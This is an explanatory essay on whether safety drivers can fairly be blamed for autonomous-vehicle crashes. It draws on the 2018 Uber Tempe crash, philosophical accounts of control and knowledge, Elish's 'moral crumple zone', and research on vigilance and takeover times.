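# Whether safety drivers can be held responsible for autonomous vehicle crashes

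## What is a safety driver, and what does it mean to hold one responsible?

A safety driver is a person whom a company employs to sit in an automated test vehicle, monitor the software as it drives, and take over when it fails. For most of a shift she has nothing to correct, and she has often covered the same route dozens of times. Suppose a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, the software does not brake, the safety driver reacts too late, and the pedestrian dies. Nobody else in the car could have prevented the death, but the company wrote the software, chose the warnings, trained her and decided that she should ride alone. Courts and regulators have had to consider whether it makes sense to hold safety drivers responsible, and for what, since an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

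Several terms refer to the person in this seat, and the task they describe is much the same. *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020), from the engineering standards body SAE International, uses "in-vehicle fallback test driver". AVSC's *Best Practice for in-vehicle fallback test driver (safety operator) selection* (2019), an industry guide, uses the same term and gives "safety operator" as an alternative. Uber's term was "vehicle operator".

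Companies still use safety drivers, even though some taxis now run without them. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), 36 companies hold a California permit to test with a driver, and six hold a permit to test without one. Permit holders logged more than 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025, of which 4.2 million were driverless, so a test driver was aboard for at least 4.8 million. The state's new rules also require a company to cover 50,000 miles with a test driver before it can test an ordinary car without one, and 500,000 miles for a heavy truck. The work carries some physical risk, and Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* relays a TechCrunch report of September 2026 on dozens of injuries to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox in the previous year,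 including sprains and whiplash from sudden stops.

### Who is watching the car

People with quite different tasks are often grouped together in arguments about blame. The usual way to distinguish them starts with SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines six levels of driving automation, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Only the middle levels are relevant here.

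At Level 2, which is driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed, but the human must supervise it constantly and be ready to take control "with or without warning", according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within set conditions, and the human may stop watching but must take over on request. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) distinguishes the two by timing, since a Level 3 handover gives an inattentive person some time to get ready. A Level 4 system must handle any trouble inside its operating conditions without relying on a human, for instance by stopping.

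The levels describe the role that a designer assigns to each party, which may differ from what the party does. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver, even though she is neglecting it. Much of the dispute over safety drivers is about whether a person could perform the assigned role, which a level cannot establish.

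An employed safety driver is hard to place on the scale of automation levels. She usually sits in a prototype of a Level 4 system, which would need no human once finished but for now needs constant supervision. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the rules that the department finalised in April, describes the test driver as someone in the driver's seat whom the company expects to monitor the road, supervise the system and take over immediately. She therefore has to be as attentive as a Level 2 driver, although her presence does not change the vehicle's classification as autonomous.

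An owner who supervises driver assistance in her own car has to watch it just as a safety driver does, but she is a customer of the company that supplies the software, not its employee. She bought the car and decides when to switch the system on, and nobody pays her or sets her hours.

The occupant of a Level 3 car, whom SAE calls a "fallback-ready user", rides like a passenger until the system asks her to take over, and then has to drive. She is not a passenger under the California DMV's definition, which covers only occupants with no role in operating the vehicle. A 2026 law-firm advisory in the National Law Review calls these handoffs "murky" because a late request from the system and a slow response from the human can both contribute to the same crash. It reports that some carmakers have retreated from Level 3 for that reason.

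A remote assistant works from outside the vehicle. Under California's rules, as summarised by the California State Assembly, a remote assistant gives a vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, and can set it a new goal, but does not drive it. A remote driver steers or brakes from a distance in real time, and is subject to separate, stricter requirements.

### What "responsible" can mean

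A safety driver can be responsible for a crash in one sense but not in another. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses, based on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: causing something, having a duty because of one's role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. Legal liability can mean either guilt for a crime or an obligation to compensate the person harmed.

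Causation is the weakest of these claims. Porter and colleagues count a factor as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. In the imagined crash, the software's failure to brake and the safety driver's late reaction both meet this test. So does the company's decision to send her out alone, if a second person would have shouted in time. A death can have many causes, and identifying them does not assign blame. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States, also separates cause from blame. Its report on Tempe, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), determines a "probable cause" but states that the agency does not assign fault or blame. Federal law keeps such reports out of civil suits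 for damages.

A safety driver has a duty to watch and intervene, and she has it before anything goes wrong. She also has a driver's ordinary duties. Under the California DMV text, test drivers must obey the traffic code whether or not the software is driving. The text is addressed to the manufacturer, which may not test on public roads unless its drivers meet that standard, so it gives duties to both the company and the driver. Porter and colleagues add that an employer can assign a duty badly. They say a duty should be clear, suited to the context and compatible with the person's other tasks, and the person must be able to carry it out with the support she has. Their example of an impossible duty is taking over an autonomous vehicle instantaneously.

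According to Porter and colleagues, a person deserves blame only if she could in practice have done otherwise, could have foreseen what might follow, and fell short of the care she owed to others. Philosophers call the first two requirements the control condition and the knowledge condition. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" to describe the worry that operators take the blame without meeting these conditions.

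Criminal guilt normally requires a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. Porter and colleagues list intention, knowledge and recklessness as such states of mind, but leave out criminal negligence, which best fits an inattentive overseer. American criminal codes commonly define a person as reckless if she knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and carries on regardless. They define her as criminally negligent if she fails to notice such a risk, and her failure is a gross departure from the care that a reasonable person would take. A safety driver who realises that she keeps missing hazards and goes on typing messages may be reckless. One who becomes absorbed in her phone and never thinks about the danger may be criminally negligent. One who glances away for a moment, as most drivers do, is probably neither, though she may still have been careless enough to be liable in a civil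 court.

Civil law is about who pays, and its vocabulary recurs in every case about automated cars:

- Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that one owed to another person, where the failure causes that person harm.
- Product liability is the responsibility of makers and sellers for harm from a defective product, whether the defect lies in the design, in the manufacture or in a missing warning.
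- Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm that does not depend on fault.
- Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work.
- Comparative fault divides responsibility for the damages among the parties by percentage.

Together, these rules can mean that an employed safety driver who is partly at fault pays nothing in practice. Suppose a jury values a family's loss at $10 million and assigns 60 percent of the fault to the company for its software, 30 percent to the safety driver and 10 percent to the pedestrian. In a state that simply reduces the award by the victim's share, the family recovers $9 million. The company owes $6 million for its own fault and, as the employer, is also liable for the driver's $3 million. If she is a contractor, which the California DMV text permits, the family may find it harder to make the company pay her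 share. An owner who was supervising her own car has no employer to pay her share, only her insurer. An employer cannot take on a driver's prison term or criminal record, so the choice of whom to prosecute matters much more to the safety driver than the choice of whom to sue.

Software can be responsible only in the senses of causing an outcome, such as a death, or performing a task. It is not a legal person and cannot owe damages or stand trial. Porter and colleagues warn that people and companies could try to avoid their own moral responsibility by talking about handing it over to a machine.

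### What the overseer had authority to do

People who defend safety drivers say they lack authority over the car, while people who blame them point out that they can brake. The word "authority" is too vague to settle the disagreement, but it has five parts, and investigators can look for evidence on each in vehicle logs, training records and staff rosters.

*Physical power to intervene* means being able to steer, brake or switch the system off. A safety driver normally can. According to the NTSB, Uber taught its operators to sit with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. A remote assistant can use only the commands that the company's interface offers, though California now requires these to include a way to immobilise the vehicle.

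A safety driver's power to brake is of little use if the hazard appears too late. To stop short of a stationary obstacle, she must be able to recognise the danger at least *t* + *v*/(2*a*) seconds before the car would reach it at its current speed, where *v* is that speed, *t* is her reaction time and *a* is the steady rate at which the brakes slow the car. At 40 miles an hour (about 18 metres per second), with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, that comes to about 2.8 seconds, or 50 metres of road. The reaction time is uncertain because a person supervising the software, unlike one driving the car herself, may first wait to see whether it will brake, and that wait uses up part of the 2.8 seconds.

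How long a safety driver waits before intervening depends on what she knows about the car: what objects it has detected, how it has classified them and what it is about to do. Uber's test software could detect an emergency and then delay braking for one second, partly to give the operator a chance to take control. The NTSB found that the software did not alert the operator when that second began.

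A safety driver needs training in the controls and in how the particular system tends to fail. Uber's course lasted at least three weeks and included closed-course exercises with motorised dummies as pedestrians. The California DMV text calls for practice in recovering from hazardous situations, and for instruction that matches the driver's experience to the system's technical maturity. A course outline is not evidence that anyone can keep up the required attention for hours.

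A say over design, staffing and shifts means influence over the decisions that determine how often a human will need to intervene and what else could prevent a collision if the software makes an error. At Uber, the company made these decisions. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which it told the NTSB was an operational decision that let it put more cars on the road. The remaining operator took over the second person's task of logging events, on a simplified tablet. Uber also arranged for the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars and braking commands could conflict. Employees can have some influence over such decisions. After the crash, for example, Uber introduced a procedure that let any employee report a safety concern and request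 that testing stop. An owner-driver cannot redesign her car, but she chooses when to drive it, for how long, and whether to use the automation.

The first four parts can be present without the last. A well-trained safety driver may have working controls, a display that shows her what the software has detected, and three clear seconds in which to brake, but be working alone on a long night shift around the same loop of road. She has what she needs to stop the car, but she cannot put a colleague in the next seat, shorten the shift or turn the factory braking back on. Each of those changes would affect either the chance that she is watching the road when she needs to brake or the harm that follows if she isn't. An investigator who checked only the first four parts would correctly conclude that she could have prevented the crash, but would not find out who decided to rely so heavily on her.

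## Is it incoherent to blame someone who lacked control?

People who think it is a mistake to blame a safety driver for a crash usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if she had control over it and knew, or should have known, what was at stake.
2. The safety driver lacked the control, the knowledge or both.
3. It is a mistake to blame a person who does not deserve it.
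4. Therefore it is a mistake to blame the safety driver for the crash.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Most philosophers accept some version of premise 1. Premise 2 is a factual claim about one person in one car, and nobody can establish it for all safety drivers just by describing their job.

Calling blame a "mistake" can mean three things. Blame is *incoherent* if the blamer's own beliefs rule it out. A juror contradicts himself if he blames the driver while believing that blame requires control and that she never had any. A juror who blames her because he wrongly thinks she had time to brake has his facts wrong, but his beliefs are consistent. Blame is *unfair* if the driver does not deserve it, or if she gets more than her share while others equally at fault get none. Blame is *useless* if it does nothing to prevent the next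 crash.

The charge that blame is unfair and the charge that it does no good need separate evidence. A driver who slept through her shift might deserve blame even if blaming her does no good, and fining a blameless driver might make her colleagues more careful even though it is plainly unfair.

### Why control and knowledge matter

Premise 1 goes back at least to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle holds that people praise and blame voluntary acts, and that either force or ignorance makes an act involuntary. Force means the cause lies outside the person and she contributes nothing, as when the wind carries her off. Ignorance means not knowing the particular circumstances, as when a man sets off a catapult when he only meant to show how it worked. A voluntary act therefore starts in a person who knows what she is doing.

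Aristotle also allows pardon for someone who does wrong under pressure that "overstrains human nature" and that nobody could withstand. A safety driver could make a similar plea if nearly everyone stops paying attention after hours of watching a machine that rarely fails, though applying the remark to boredom is a stretch because Aristotle seems to have threats and suffering in mind. He also connects control with the usefulness of blame. He argues that legislators punish to discourage wrongdoing, and that there is no gain in persuading someone not to feel hot or hungry.

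The philosopher John Martin Fischer, who developed an influential modern account of control with Mark Ravizza, distinguishes two kinds of control in *The Value of Moral Responsibility* (1999). *Regulative control* requires real alternatives, while *guidance control* does not, and Fischer argues that responsibility requires only guidance control. Suppose a safety driver decides to read her messages, unaware that a fault has jammed the brake pedal. She could not have stopped the car, but she had guidance control over her reading and can be held responsible for it.

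According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art*, an agent has guidance control when her action comes from a process in her, such as deliberation, that is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. Being responsive means both recognising reasons to act differently and being able to act on them. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman would not stop waltzing for $100 but would for $1,000 or any larger sum. Her pattern of responses makes sense, so she has guidance control even if she would keep dancing on hearing that her mother was hurt. If she would stop for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001, something would be wrong with the process. Owning the process means having come to see oneself as someone whose conduct affects the world and whom others may fairly hold to account.

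On this account, a safety driver who would put her phone away if her supervisor got into the car is responsive to reasons and therefore controls her phone use. A driver whose mind has wandered without her noticing is a harder case, because the process that keeps her from looking up may not be responsive to reasons to look up.

Fischer's distinction is less helpful with the death itself. A safety driver is usually blamed for failing to prevent something. If the jammed pedal meant that nobody in her seat could have prevented the death, she may be to blame for reading, but it is hard to see how she could be to blame for failing to save the pedestrian, since that would require that she could have made a difference.

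*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists four things a person may need to be aware of to meet the knowledge condition: what she is doing, its moral significance, its possible consequences, and her alternatives. In its example, John presses a button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If he thought the button was a light switch, he has an excuse, unless he is to blame for not knowing, perhaps because he threw away the instructions unread or ignored a warning sign. For a safety driver, the equivalent would be skipping the training on what the software cannot detect.

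Philosophers disagree about whether the awareness has to be conscious at the time. Some say it does, which leads to a regress. If John acted in ignorance, he is to blame only if he is to blame for his ignorance, and that requires him to have done something earlier while consciously aware that it was wrong and might leave him ignorant. Few people ever do this, so very little carelessness would be blameworthy. Opponents reply that a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy seems blameworthy even though the allergy never crossed her mind, and that requiring conscious awareness would let people escape blame by not thinking.

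The dispute matters here because an inattentive safety driver is often someone who never thought about the danger. A strict rule would excuse her, but it would also excuse a manager who cut the crew from two people to one without considering what might happen. So someone who wants to shift the blame from the driver to the company cannot rely on the strict rule and needs to argue that the driver had less opportunity than the manager to recognize the danger or act on it.

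### The wrong person, or nobody

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, suggests why operators tend to take the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, although she had limited control over it. This protects the technology and its reputation at the operator's expense. Elish says this can happen by accident or by design.

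One of her two main cases is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the feedwater, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed the valve's position. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

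Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident and made it worse. But she objects that press coverage concentrated on them, even though plant managers had known about problems with the clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. The managers had also directed workers to test valves in a way that cut corners. Even the presidential commission, which found systemic problems, wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

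Her other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down, and the aircraft stalled. Two features of the design made recovery harder. Each pilot's stick gave no physical sign of what the other was doing, so at one point one pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back. And once the nose was far too high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. The warning then came back when a pilot began to correct the problem. French investigators listed several causes, including inadequate training and system feedback, but American headlines concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on other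 aircraft.

Elish connects the blame to aviation rules. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Regulators also certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When a handover goes badly, then, the autopilot has met its standard, and the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. A company that certified a test car on the assumption that a human would take over promptly would put its safety driver in the same position.

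Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer and its software, not on the technicians. She suggests that this was partly because the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, the machine had plainly failed to do what its designers intended, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Moral crumple zones are more likely to form just after a dramatic accident, when the operator visibly did something wrong and the engineering evidence is not yet public. The Tempe crash fits that description. Within days, the public had seen video of the driver looking down, and the police chief had told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault.

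Elish chose well-known accidents and read the coverage, so her article is good evidence that the pattern occurs but cannot establish how often. She also says she is writing about public perceptions, mainly American ones, and not about legal liability. Claiming that people *misattribute* responsibility requires some account of where it belongs. The operators in both of her cases made real errors, so the cases support the charge of unfairness much better than the charge of incoherence.

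The legal counterpart of the moral crumple zone is the "liability sink", in which the person nearest the accident ends up legally liable because she is the easiest to pursue. Porter and colleagues describe the risk that a doctor who follows a bad recommendation from a decision-support AI will bear the whole liability, particularly in a hospital that encourages staff to defer to the software. Porter and colleagues propose to check for such injustice with their criteria for a well-assigned duty and for moral blame.

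Porter and colleagues apply the idea to the Uber driver, and their verdict is more mixed than the term suggests. They say she had "certainly been acting negligently", but they object that she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures and a poor safety culture at the company. One can accept this objection to how liability was distributed and still blame her.

For employed safety drivers, the liability sink is mainly a problem in criminal law, because a family seeking damages has a strong reason to sue the company. A prosecutor lacks that incentive and may find it easier to present one person's phone records to a jury than a series of decisions by engineers and managers.

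A different worry is that nobody is to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" and was concerned with machines that learn. If a machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, its makers may be unable to predict it and its users may be unable to control it. Both then have an excuse, although someone has been hurt. Elish, by contrast, claims that somebody is to blame, but that the public has picked the wrong person or only one of the right ones.

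The two views recommend different things after a crash. If there is a real responsibility gap, it would be as wrong to blame the company as the safety driver. If there is a moral crumple zone, investigators should look beyond the driver to those who designed and ran the system. Both views can be true, since people who find nobody obviously at fault may blame the driver. But a gap exists only if nobody had enough control, and many of the decisions behind a test programme are ordinary ones. A company that chooses how many people sit in the car, or whether to leave the factory braking on, knows what it is choosing, even if the software is unpredictable.

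Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to prevent gaps by design. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. They point out that being present, or even able to intervene, is not enough. A person may be able to influence only a minor part of what happens, may have too little information, or may be unable to respond properly in the circumstances. To define what is enough, they adapt Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control and apply it to people and machines together. They arrive at two conditions:

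- *Tracking*: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- *Tracing*: it must always be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That person needs to understand what the system can do and her own moral responsibility for its effects.

If a test car's software misclassifies a pedestrian and the car therefore does not slow down, it fails the tracking condition because it is not responding to the fact that matters most. The tracing condition fails if the only person the company could hold responsible is a safety driver who does not know how the software behaves in an emergency. These conditions are requirements for designers and do not determine whom to blame after a crash. But a company that chooses to deploy a system without meeting them can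 be blamed for that choice.

### Earlier choices, shared blame and strict liability

Critics can accept that a safety driver had no control at the moment of the crash but reply that she had given it up. Philosophers also call this reasoning tracing, although here the term concerns blame for an earlier choice and not the design of a system. Aristotle gives the example of someone who throws a stone and cannot call it back, but could have kept hold of it. He also mentions laws that doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk. Timpe (2018), in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, doubts that anyone could explain without an idea like tracing why a drunk driver is responsible for running over a pedestrian.

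Tracing has a limit that matters for safety drivers. The philosopher Manuel Vargas, whose argument Timpe sets out, argues that the earlier choice must itself meet both conditions, so the person must have made it freely and been reasonably able to foresee the outcome. He gives the example of Paulina, who freezes when an alligator approaches her small son. Years earlier she could have had therapy for her fear of such animals, so she had some control over what led to her freezing, but she had no children then and no reason to think that the fear would ever endanger one.

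Timpe thinks Vargas overstates the problem. One way to limit it is to describe the foreseeable outcome more generally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers require the person to have foreseen the specific kind of harm that occurred, while others require only that she foresaw someone might be hurt. The more general requirement seems right for driving, because a safety driver doesn't need to picture a woman with a bicycle on a particular road to know why she should look where the car is going.

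"She chose to look away" is a good reply to the argument that a safety driver can't be blamed because she lacked control. She made that choice seconds or minutes before the crash, the danger was obvious, and the company was paying her to watch the road. "She chose to take the job" is a poor reply, because accepting a difficult job isn't careless and a new recruit may sincerely expect to stay alert for a whole shift. The company has more experience of how drivers' attention fades, so the same reasoning traces responsibility back to the people who designed the job. Replacing one driver with another will not help if the job demands more than people can do.

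Habits fall in between. After months without incident, a driver may start to glance away for longer without deciding to. She then resembles the people in Vargas's examples, who acquire a disposition without foreseeing its effects. But once she catches herself missing things, she can ask for a break, report the problem or carry on. If she carries on, she is accountable in a way she was not before.

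Another question is how much blame the earlier choice can support. Simkulet's *On Derivative Moral Responsibility and the Epistemic Connection Required for Moral Responsibility* (2015) treats responsibility for later events as a by-product of responsibility for the original choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman goes further and denies that consequences make a person any more blameworthy than her wrong decision already did. If two safety drivers read their phones for the same ten seconds on similar roads, and only one hits and kills a pedestrian, they are equally blameworthy on Zimmerman's view. The law and most people treat them very differently. Someone who shares his view could blame the driver in the fatal crash for looking away and still object to punishing her severely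 when the other driver gets only a warning.

Another reply to the argument is that blame can be shared. If a mechanic skips a brake inspection and the driver then speeds, both can be to blame for the crash. Moral blame does not have to add up to a fixed total, unlike the percentages courts use to divide damages, so evidence against a company does not by itself clear its safety driver, or vice versa. Uber's failures can support premise 2 only if some of them deprived the driver of control or knowledge.

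Some of a company's failures reduce the driver's blame. Devitt (2022), writing about AI in military targeting, describes "cooked apples", good people whom an institution puts in conditions where they can hardly act well. On Devitt's account, a person is blameworthy only if she understood the situation, could intervene, and had autonomy over her decision. Poor information excuses her unless she kept herself uninformed. A company that withholds a warning or schedules an exhausting shift has therefore done wrong and also weakened the case against the driver. If it kept poor maintenance records that had nothing to do with the crash, that would reflect badly on the company but would not reduce her blame. The company's blame thus sometimes reduces the driver's, but not always, and we need to know what caused the crash to tell when it does.

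Elish would add that the public and the authorities often act as though blaming one party left less blame for the others, and may stop looking once they have found a culprit. This is a fair criticism of how people assign blame and a reason to investigate the company before deciding whether to charge the driver, but it does not make the driver's own conduct any better.

Lawyers also object that courts routinely hold people liable without fault, under the rules of strict and vicarious liability. These rules are coherent. They assign the cost of an accident to someone, sometimes because that party is well placed to insure against it or reduce the risk. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly distinguish strict liability, which they say requires only a fairly simple causal connection, from criminal responsibility, which usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

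Strict liability shows that someone who lacked control can still owe compensation. But a duty to pay is not blame, so the argument against blaming such a person still stands. A company can compensate a family in full under strict liability without anyone finding that it did wrong. The usual reasons for strict liability also apply far better to a company that owns a fleet than to the safety driver it employs, who can neither redesign the software nor spread the cost over millions of miles.

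Strict *criminal* liability is harder to defend. Porter and colleagues note that it exists, often for regulatory offences, and that it does not require a guilty state of mind. A legislature could make it a crime to be the safety driver in a fatal crash, whatever she knew or did, and judges could apply that law consistently. But a conviction normally expresses condemnation, and condemning someone for what she could not have avoided would be unfair for the reasons Aristotle gave. Legislators who passed such a law while believing that criminal condemnation requires control would also be incoherent.

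### Two safety drivers

Two hypothetical cases show the limits of the argument. In both, the car is travelling at 40 miles an hour. At that speed, a driver needs about 2.8 seconds of warning, including reaction time, to stop before hitting a pedestrian.

Dana, a safety driver, is watching the road with her hands near the wheel. A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and nobody could have seen him sooner. The car sounds an alarm 1.2 seconds before it hits him. She moves for the brake as soon as she hears it, but the car hits him before her foot reaches the pedal. She is rested and has followed her training, and nobody has told her that the software could react so late.

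The argument works for Dana. She could not have prevented the death, and her failure can't be traced to any earlier choice she made. A prosecutor who accepts these facts and the control condition would contradict himself by blaming her. Blaming her would also be unfair, and it would be useless as a lesson to other drivers, because she did everything they could learn to do. Her employer may still owe the pedestrian's family compensation, and its engineers may have to explain the late alarm.

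Ruth is also well rested. An hour into her shift, she decides that the car can manage alone, reclines her seat and goes to sleep. Twenty minutes later, a pedestrian crosses a straight, well-lit road ahead, in full view for six seconds. The software does not brake, and Ruth wakes when the car hits the pedestrian.

The period that matters starts before the crash, when Ruth was awake, knew why she was in the car and chose to stop watching. If premise 2 were only about the moment of the crash, the argument would excuse her even more completely than Dana, because she had less control and knew less at that moment. That would be absurd. It is coherent and fair to blame Ruth for choosing to stop watching and for the death, which an attentive driver could have prevented with six seconds of warning. This remains true if the company was reckless to send her out alone, though it would be unfair to punish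 her and ignore the company. Whether punishing her would make other safety drivers more careful is a separate question.

If Ruth's pedestrian had stepped out 1.2 seconds before the impact, as Dana's did, staying awake would not have saved him. Ruth would be just as much to blame for going to sleep, and a court could discipline or punish her for creating a danger. But it could no longer coherently find that he died because she was asleep.

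Most real lapses are less clear than either case. Suppose a third driver has told her manager that she finds the route hard to watch. In the ninth hour of a night shift, she tries to stay alert but drifts off without noticing. She made no decision like Ruth's, but she may have had some warning that she was getting drowsy, and she could perhaps have pulled over. How much blame she deserves depends on whether people in her position can tell that their attention is failing and can act in time.

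## Can a person reliably watch a car that drives itself?

In the 1940s, psychologists began to measure how long people can keep watch, after British airborne radar operators missed submarines late in their patrols. Norman Mackworth, at Cambridge, had people watch a pointer for two hours as it moved round a blank clock face in small, regular steps, and press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour, although the task had not become harder. Those who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their performance.

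Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a process partly because they distrust the human operator, then leave her the tasks they could not automate. She mostly watches, and takes over only when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when she needs the most skill and has had the least practice. A safety driver is unlikely to forget how to brake, but she has to work out what the car is about to do before she can tell that it is wrong. If she were driving, she would already know what she was about to do.

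The third idea is automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less closely when it rarely fails. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the evidence in 2010 and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for people's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

Mackworth's watchers tried to catch every jump but missed some. A complacent person, by contrast, turns to something else because checking the machine so seldom reveals a problem. That is dangerous in a test car, though it is sensible in a lift.

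The temptation grows as the software improves. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, averaged about 1.1 disengagements (handovers from the software to the human) per 1,000 miles in California between September 2014 and November 2015, according to Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*. In 2019 Waymo's rate was one per 13,182 miles, according to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*. At an average of 25 miles an hour, a test driver would have gone about 36 hours between disengagements in the earlier period and 527 hours, or 66 eight-hour shifts, in 2019.

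Driving experiments support the theory, with some qualifications. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by Greenlee and colleagues, who asked people to press a button whenever they noticed a hazard during a 40-minute simulated drive. People supervising driver assistance did about as well overall as people driving manually, but their performance fell more steeply as the drive went on, and they became worse at telling hazards from harmless events.

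Fatigue can set in sooner than that. For *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021), researchers using a simulator at Ford relied on a monotonous automated drive in the afternoon, rather than sleep deprivation, to make participants tired. Based on earlier studies, they expected signs of fatigue within 15 minutes.

Google saw much worse behaviour on real roads. In 2012 and 2013 it lent cars with an early self-driving system for freeways to employees who had not worked on it, gave them two hours of training and told them to supervise the system constantly. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework*, a 2022 company report by Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, says every participant was clearly inattentive at some point. Some used their phones at length, and some slept for extended periods, although they all knew the company was monitoring them. Incautious behaviour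 occurred in 11 percent of sessions under 15 minutes and 66 percent of sessions over 30 minutes.

Some of that difference is expected, because a longer session gives people more time to slip. But if the risk had stayed at 11 percent for each quarter of an hour, only about 37 percent of hour-long sessions would have included a lapse. Unless the long sessions were very long, participants became more likely to lapse as they went on.

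### How long a takeover takes

Even a driver who is paying attention needs time to act. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies, with 4,556 participants, that measured the time from an alert or the appearance of a hazard until the person braked, steered or pressed a button. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, and averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. For Level 2 systems, where the person is supposed to be watching the road, the average was 2.14 seconds.

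At 40 miles an hour, a safety driver who takes 2.14 seconds to react instead of 1.5 needs about 3.4 seconds of warning instead of 2.8, or 61 metres of road instead of 50.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies, to estimate how much particular circumstances matter:

| Change in circumstances | Average effect on takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower | Statistically significant |
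| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and without another task | 1.19 seconds slower | Five studies or fewer |
| Visual task without a handheld device | 0.29 seconds slower | Statistically significant |
| Alert, compared with no alert | 0.58 seconds faster | Statistically significant |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster | Statistically significant |
| Alert by sound, compared with a visual alert only | 1.41 seconds faster | Five studies or fewer |

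A car travelling at 40 miles an hour goes about 24 metres in the extra 1.33 seconds that a driver using a handheld device needs to take over. The benefit of an alert is less certain. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports that alerts reduce take-over time by 64.7 percent, a much larger effect than the 0.58 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found.

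In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles and noted that some drivers typically need far more time than average to take over from the car. A test programme that allowed only the average time would therefore give many drivers too little.

Nearly all the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used simulators, and only five used a real car. Takeover times look shorter in records from real cars. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers and calculate an average of 1.14 seconds, although the manufacturers' own averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The difference between the simulator and real-car results may partly reflect who was in the driver's seat and how the companies measured the time, as well as the use of simulators.

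### Seeing a hazard without acting

The usual remedy for inattention is to make people look at the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether that is enough. The researchers, who worked for Volvo, ran three experiments on a test track with 106 drivers, who supervised a car that drove itself very reliably. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the drivers had to intervene to avoid.

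Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it, although they had been told explicitly about the system's limits. Victor and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch of expectations. The drivers saw the object but did not understand in time that they had to act.

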